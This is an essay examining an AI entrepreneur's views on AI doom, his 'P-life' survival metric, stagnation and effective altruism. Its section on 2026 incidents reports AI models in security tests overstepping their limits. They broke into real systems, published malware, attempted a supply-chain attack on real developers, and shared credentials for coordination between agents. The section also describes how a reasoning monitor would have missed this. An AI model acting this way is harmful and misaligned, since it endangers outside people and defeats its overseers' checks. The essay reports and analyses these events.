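The people who worry most about AI don't think the probability of catastrophe is tiny. Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher who appeared in the same Manifold series as Nixon, put his P(doom) at "10 to 90%". His definition of doom included futures in which humanity survives but never fulfils its potential. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* Nixon mentions as an example of this way of thinking, estimated the risk from AI at about one in ten over the next century. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023.

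These numbers could be badly wrong, and Hoogland's range is so wide that it is hardly an estimate. But anyone who calls them a mugging must first show that the true probability is tiny. Nixon partly accepts this. He said that dropping everything to work on the problem is rational if there is "some substantial probability of actual catastrophe", and that Yudkowsky and Soares would do roughly what he does if they shared his view of the odds.

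His charge is stronger against one argument for working on existential risk. Some philosophers argue that because trillions of people might live in the future, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth more than any good done today. That argument does depend mostly on the size of the stakes, which can dictate every other decision, much as the mugger's threat does. But a person can reject that calculation and still think a one-in-ten chance of dying from AI deserves attention.

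### The word "alignment", and misuse

Nixon says that "alignment" once meant the specific problem of keeping an AI system serving human interests while it acted without human feedback and rewrote itself in unpredictable ways. In his view, people lost sight of this problem years ago and now use the word for training a chatbot to give acceptable answers, or even for censorship. He suspects that when a concept turns out to be irrelevant, people redefine it instead of dropping it.

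The word "alignment" has broadened, and Nixon helped to broaden it. His 2019 post with Vendrov was about aligning Facebook's feed, which does not rewrite itself. They argued that the lessons would carry over to AGI, so they evidently saw some connection between the two meanings. The connection is closer now, because companies turn the same chatbots into agents that work for hours without supervision and keep whatever habits they picked up in training. Nixon does allow that the old problem might be "vaguely relevant" to projects that attempt recursive self-improvement, which is how Infinity describes its own work.

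He also separates accidents from misuse. He says a terrorist can get help from a language model, just as they can from Google search. He approves of safety researchers such as Dan Hendrycks turning to the risks of hacking and biological weapons, because these raise concrete questions that people can test, such as whether someone can get a model to help make a weapon and how much it helps. But he says this has little to do with a self-improving AI that escapes control, and that the AI safety field would not exist if misuse had been the only worry.

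Misuse is happening. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted over eight months in seven areas, including hacking and biological misuse. Recent evidence gives less support to separating misuse from accidents. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that harm can come from agents' unintended actions as well as from misuse, after agents acted outside their instructions in a British security test in the summer of 2026. Hacking skill makes a model more useful to criminals and also makes its accidents worse.

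Nixon's favourite example of a false alarm is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the largest version until November for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Nixon says the release was safe and that the fear showed how miscalibrated people can be. Few would now disagree that the release was safe. But under Nixon's own division of AI risks, the GPT-2 scare was about misuse, so it is weak evidence on whether people are wrong to fear losing control of a much more capable system. It is a better argument against treating every new model as an emergency.

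### The wish to save the world

When the interviewer asked Nixon whether he thought the rationalists were looking for an apocalypse because they wanted to be heroes, he said yes. He pointed to *On Saving the World*, a blog post in which Soares describes deciding to save the world, and to effective altruists who say openly that they were searching for the most effective thing they could do. On this view, nothing could be more effective than preventing the end of the world. On NET Society, he described the appeal more sympathetically, as a life on which the whole future of civilization depends. He thinks many of the people drawn to it had lost a religion and were looking for another source of meaning.

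Even if all of this is true, the danger could still be real. Nixon accepts this, and says that if the threat is real, wanting to avert it is "the most admirable thing". But a motive can make a person's testimony worth less. If some people would believe in an AI apocalypse whatever the evidence, their belief is very little evidence for one. Their arguments are no weaker, because anyone can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it.

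For similar reasons, Nixon discounts the fears that heads of AI companies express in public. They need the trust of both employees who worry about extinction and employees who want to build as fast as possible, and he thinks their public statements reflect this. That seems a fair reason not to rely on their statements, but they also have a strong financial reason to play down the danger.

The same suspicion applies to Nixon, whose company would lose a lot if the world decided that automating AI research was too dangerous. He says his own community has a "creator complex" instead of a saviour complex, and calls it "a different category of God complex". His history of Yudkowsky also fits the theory badly. By Nixon's account, Yudkowsky was "the original Accelerationist", who set out to build superintelligence and bring about the singularity, a sudden and total transformation by technology. That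 role already offered him the chance to be a hero. He gave it up because he came to believe that self-improving AI would end in disaster, so the wish to be a hero doesn't explain which side he took.

Nixon has not always treated the fear as a psychological need. When the NET Society host called the worriers naive, he replied that progress might speed up until nobody could understand or control it, and he called many such expectations "relatively grounded". He made a better case for the fear in that reply than the one he gave Manifold.

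### The incidents of 2026

On NET Society, Nixon also said that people in the labs were becoming less apocalyptic, because "we are not all dead yet" and no foreseeable capability looked catastrophic. A few months later, the public learned of several accidents of roughly the kind he had once worked to prevent.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards in Anthropic's products.

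The case that most concerned Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository and got into a real company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed other copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the history, they were much more likely to recognize a real system.

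That last result is awkward for Nixon's approach at Google Brain, where he wanted models to estimate how likely they were to be wrong. Mythos 5 could apparently judge its surroundings fairly well until it had a task to finish, so a calibration test on isolated questions might have missed the problem entirely. Anthropic called this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a tendency to pursue a task even when doing so could cause harm. That behavior somewhat resembles the old genie's, even though it arose in a neural network.

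AISI's case began in July 2026 under conditions that its *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. The technical paper that Willison quoted reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. None succeeded, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it depends on. The model created an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to get an open-source project's maintainer to cooperate. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model wrote in its reasoning that the website was probably real but treated the developers as part of the exercise.

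The institute's technical paper left unclear how far the model had recognized that it was acting against real people. In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which again examined why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

None of these incidents involved runaway self-improvement. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything, which fits Nixon's view better than Yudkowsky's. The British tests were less reassuring about coordination, since in a separate run one agent left its login details in public for others to use and later wrote instructions for working together. People who thought in February that catastrophe was unlikely have no strong reason to change their minds because of these incidents alone, but they do have a reason to stop treating accidents as a problem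 of an older kind of AI.

Nixon could take some comfort from what Anthropic reported next. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also said that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. However, its tests before release had given no warning of a problem this serious, and one kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that nothing was real. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true here, so Anthropic was cautious about how far the results would apply outside a test.

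## What does Nixon think should be done with AI, and is that still effective altruism?

Nixon expects heart disease, cancer and other ordinary illnesses to kill most people now alive. He told Steve Hsu, the host of Manifold, that Hsu was much more likely to die of ageing than in an AI catastrophe. If Nixon is right, the main danger to people today is that medicine will improve too slowly. He wants to use AI to speed up medical progress.

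### P-life

Nixon proposes replacing P(doom) with "P-life", the probability that people now alive survive. An AI catastrophe would lower P-life, but so would anything that delays a cure for ageing. He argues that this lets people care about extinction without making everything depend on it.

He means much more by survival than reaching old age. He hopes AI will help researchers reverse ageing, replace organs and perhaps back up a person's mind through a brain–computer interface. Curing cancer alone wouldn't be enough, because someone who escapes cancer may get Alzheimer's five years later. He likes the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey's idea of a bridge, in which early treatments keep people alive long enough to benefit from better ones.

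Nixon puts his own P-life at 10 to 15%, though it isn't entirely clear what the figure measures. He first defined P-life as the chance that everyone lives, then spoke of most people alive today, and then gave the number for "someone at my age". The chance that literally everyone lives is zero, since about 170,000 people die every day. Nixon, who left college in 2015 and can wait decades for a cure, also has much better odds than an eighty-year-old. The most sensible reading is probably an average over everyone now alive, which would presumably be lower than his own odds.

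He gave no formula, but a simple version multiplies two chances. Let *d* be the probability of an AI catastrophe and *c* the chance that, without one, cures arrive in time:

$$P_{\text{life}} = (1 - d) \times c$$

As an invented example, suppose fast AI progress gives people a 20% chance of a cure in time, while slow progress gives them 12% and carries a 1% risk of doom. Slow progress yields a P-life of 0.99 × 12%, or 11.9%. Fast progress yields a higher P-life if its risk of doom is below about 41%. At a 40% risk it yields 12.0%, so anyone who followed P-life strictly would accept a 40% chance of extinction to raise P-life by about a tenth of a percentage point.

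One reason for this strange result is that P-life treats all deaths alike. A child who dies in an AI catastrophe next year counts the same as someone who dies of old age at ninety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead. He considers only people who already exist, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, giving a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it gives people more years on average as long as the risk of immediate extinction is below 97%.

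Bostrom's life expectancies change the invented example as follows, if any catastrophe happens at once:

| What the calculation counts | Fast progress is better if its risk of doom is below |
|---|---|
| Chance of survival (P-life) | 41% |
| Years of life, if a cure gives people 1,400 | 36% |
| Years of life, if a cure gives people 60 | 5% |

The last row uses Bostrom's more modest case, where medicine adds only 20 years. Most of the willingness to gamble therefore comes from assuming a cure would let people live for more than a thousand years. P-life makes this hard to notice because it doesn't count any benefit from a longer life that still ends.

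Both approaches can favour a pause. A pause raises P-life if it reduces the risk of doom enough to outweigh the deaths that occur during the wait. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it grows with the initial danger. The best delay is shorter when safety research is very fast or very slow, because the danger either falls quickly or hardly falls at all. For many of the cases he models, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still called the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

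### The people left out

P-life and Bostrom's models both leave out everyone who has not been born yet. Bostrom acknowledges this in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he wrote that anyone looking for the best timeline overall would have to consider other important factors.

Longtermists, the effective altruists who give great weight to future generations, would reach a very different answer. Their best-known argument comes from an earlier Bostrom essay. *Astronomical Waste* estimated that more than 10<sup>23</sup> humans could eventually live if humanity spread through space. In the invented example, fast progress gives living people an extra eight-percentage-point chance of a cure, worth about 640 million lives. If 10<sup>23</sup> future lives are at stake, raising extinction risk by roughly one in 150 trillion cancels that gain. The acceptable risk of doom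 then falls from 41% to barely above the 1% risk under slow progress.

Nixon sees "a really beautiful elegance" in this ethics, but says following it may mean sacrificing a whole living generation as well as oneself. He also calls it a Pascal's mugging. P-life avoids this problem by leaving out the people whose large numbers the argument depends on. Nixon has not defended that moral choice in any detail.

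Matthew Barnett does defend it in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. He argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and that people would laugh at such a forecast in a debate about housing or war. He adds that an AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of its own, so the disaster would be the death of 8 billion people, and intelligent life could still spread through space.

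The second argument will only reassure people who value an AI civilisation about as much as a human one. A commenter, Charlie Guthmann, replied to the first that some broad outcomes are predictable even when the details aren't. Someone who knew five million years ago that humans were coming could have predicted little about the future of chimpanzees, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and chimpanzees would decline. Extinction is also easier to forecast than most things, because it is permanent.

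Barnett also points out that almost every story in which AI wipes out humanity assumes an extraordinarily capable system, and that a system that capable could also cure ageing. Nixon thinks doom is unlikely partly because he doubts that such a system will come soon, but the same doubt should lower his hopes for a cure. He could answer that finding an antibody takes only speed and a good test, whereas taking over the world takes a mind far better than ours. That answer is plausible for some cancers, but less so for ageing, which he considers a harder problem.

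### Stagnation

When Manifold's interviewer asked whether he worried about job losses, Nixon said he worried instead about too little progress. He attributes his low P-life to culture and politics as well as to the science. He thinks that, by default, fear of an apocalypse will do to AI what environmentalists did to nuclear power, especially in the United States and Europe. He says climate activists have already built the means to stop a technology, and that others can reuse them. He also accuses bioethicists of blocking stem-cell research and basic experiments, and called many of them "more responsible for the deaths of massive numbers of people than anyone else".

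Nixon offered no figures for this and named no treatment that patients would otherwise have. The deaths he has in mind are hard to count because nobody can identify the patients an undeveloped drug would have saved. But ethics review has benefits too. The US Congress required it after government researchers had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades. The nuclear comparison works only if people exaggerate the danger of AI as Nixon thinks they exaggerated the danger of reactors, and he and his critics disagree about whether they do.

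His interest in stagnation goes back at least to 2020, when he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo compiled *Thiel on Progress and Stagnation*, about a hundred pages of statements by the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel argues that since around 1970 progress has been fast in "bits", meaning software, and slow in "atoms", such as energy and transport. Because the document consists of quotations, it doesn't by itself show that Nixon agreed with Thiel, but he has since made the argument himself. He cited the end of Concorde's supersonic flights and America's failure to build railways on NET Society, and he told Manifold that without AI there would be almost no important technological progress.

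Nixon thinks countries usually need a rival to make them try. He says that without competition from China, both the American left and right would oppose AI. As an example, he says the United States lost interest in the Moon once the Soviet Union collapsed, but the last Apollo landing was in 1972, almost twenty years before that.

His one specific complaint about AI law is about SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Nixon called this "limitation" unreasonable and said that models of that size are quite safe. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans and to be able to shut the models down, but it would not have banned the models.

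A better objection to the threshold is that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, so SB 1047 would have missed them. This supports Nixon's view that the threshold was in the wrong place, but it doesn't show that the models on either side of it are safe.

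### The forecast so far

Since Manifold published the interview on 12 February 2026, AI capabilities have grown quickly and the US government has taken more control than its speeches about deregulation suggested. In June an executive order set up a "voluntary framework" for giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

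Congress may go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

Nixon was right to expect governments to intervene, but a withdrawal of under three weeks is much milder than what happened to nuclear power. He was also imagining the next twenty years, so ten months is too short to show whether he was right. His prediction was also partly about medicine. If labs keep building better models but hospitals and regulators prevent patients from benefiting, rising test scores would be weak evidence about P-life.

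He also contradicted the forecast. On NET Society he said "there's no controlling the progress anymore", because rival companies and Chinese labs would carry on even if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped. He may mean that Western governments will hold back their own countries while AI advances elsewhere, which is different from fear stopping AI. Even then, a cure that Chinese researchers found would still help people in California if their doctors could prescribe it.

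### A house for people who build

Nixon comes from the rationalist world he criticises. He read all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on how to think, and still praises Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. But the rationalist group houses he found in Berkeley around 2016 and 2017 frustrated him. He complained that the residents "write blog posts, but they typically don't start companies". At Harvard he had come to see Tesla and SpaceX as the way to change the world.

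By his own account, though, the blog posts had enormous practical effects. He says Thiel met Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, at the Singularity Summit, a conference that grew out of Yudkowsky's circle, and later invested in the company. Elon Musk then helped found OpenAI because he feared what Hassabis might build, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it too careless. He finds it ironic that fear of AI produced two of the companies now racing to build it. Nixon says Yudkowsky did more to make superintelligence a reality than the people who run the labs.

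Nixon kept the communal living when he set up his own houses, but made building things their purpose. At early gatherings everyone gave a speech about what was worth creating and why. His original plan for AGI House borrowed from US Navy SEAL training. Students would spend five 16-hour days writing every standard machine-learning algorithm from scratch, including every kind of recommender system. The plan shrank to one-day hackathons, where people from different companies build something together and release it. There is also a weekly reading group. Nixon says that 16 of his 70 housemates have gone on to found very valuable companies, though he admits that houses abroad, including one in Seoul, were harder to run than he had hoped.

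Nixon describes the ethos of the house as a way to be a good person, which is to "unleash your heroic creation". This is quite different from effective altruism, because it is a call to make something remarkable and includes no method for choosing between, say, a cancer drug and a website generator.

### "Kind of" an effective altruist

Nixon admits that AGI House has an accelerationist brand. He told NET Society he was comfortable with that because he thinks failing to make progress is more dangerous than a runaway AI. He also thinks effective altruists are wrong to see effective accelerationism (e/acc) as a reaction to them. In his view, its members are reacting to the decline of American technology and manufacturing, and to the ideas that caused it. This may be true of many members, but the people who named the movement clearly knew about effective altruism.

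Nixon doesn't call himself an accelerationist, and told Manifold, "I don't do the sides thing". He then said he would "kind of identify" as an effective altruist of the original sort, who thinks the most effectively altruistic thing to do is save everyone's life with superintelligence. He called this "obvious" if the probability of doom is low.

There is a good case for taking him at his word. Many early effective altruists looked for the cheapest ways to save people alive today, such as malaria nets. Ageing and disease kill far more people than malaria, so if there were a real chance of curing them, working on it would be an excellent cause by the movement's usual standard of scale. Using evidence to do the most good doesn't require longtermism or any particular estimate of the risk from AI. When Barnett and two colleagues founded Mechanize in 2025, a well-known activist called him a sellout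 and a traitor. Others on the EA Forum defended his right to call himself an effective altruist, arguing that people who sincerely follow the evidence will sometimes disagree.

The movement's priorities have also broadened. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, urged effective altruists to work on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems and their power to persuade. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observed that longtermists now pay more attention to AI risks other than extinction, perhaps partly because alignment looks more promising than it did. Neither argues for developing AI faster, but people can now be near the centre of the movement without working on preventing extinction.

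The objections on the Forum are mostly about speed. The usual case for delay is that it gives researchers time to improve alignment and governments time to write good rules. Barnett replies that aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. One commenter, titotal, agreed that people adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that adapting is harder when everything changes quickly. Another, Guy Raveh, suggested speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down language models. That would seem to suit Nixon's hopes for cancer treatment. Barnett doubts it would do much, because new medicine depends on whole industries. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed large plants for liquefying helium. He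 thinks general AI agents would help most, and that what makes them useful also makes them dangerous.

Barnett would delay AI by a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to cut it by one, because by his estimate nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At 170,000 deaths a day, the number is closer to 620 million, and AI could not have saved all of them. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay is worth it only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If there is only a 15% chance that AI would prevent them, which is the top of Nixon's range for his own survival, the threshold drops to about 0.12 points. Nixon's pessimism about cures therefore makes delay easier to justify, even without counting future generations.

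So his conclusion doesn't obviously follow from a low probability of doom. It also depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk and how likely AI is to deliver the cures. Nixon has not estimated either, nor has he compared building AI research agents with other ways of raising P-life, such as funding research on ageing or campaigning for faster drug trials. An effective altruist would normally want that comparison before choosing a cause, and it seems especially important for someone who thinks politics is one of the main obstacles to a cure.
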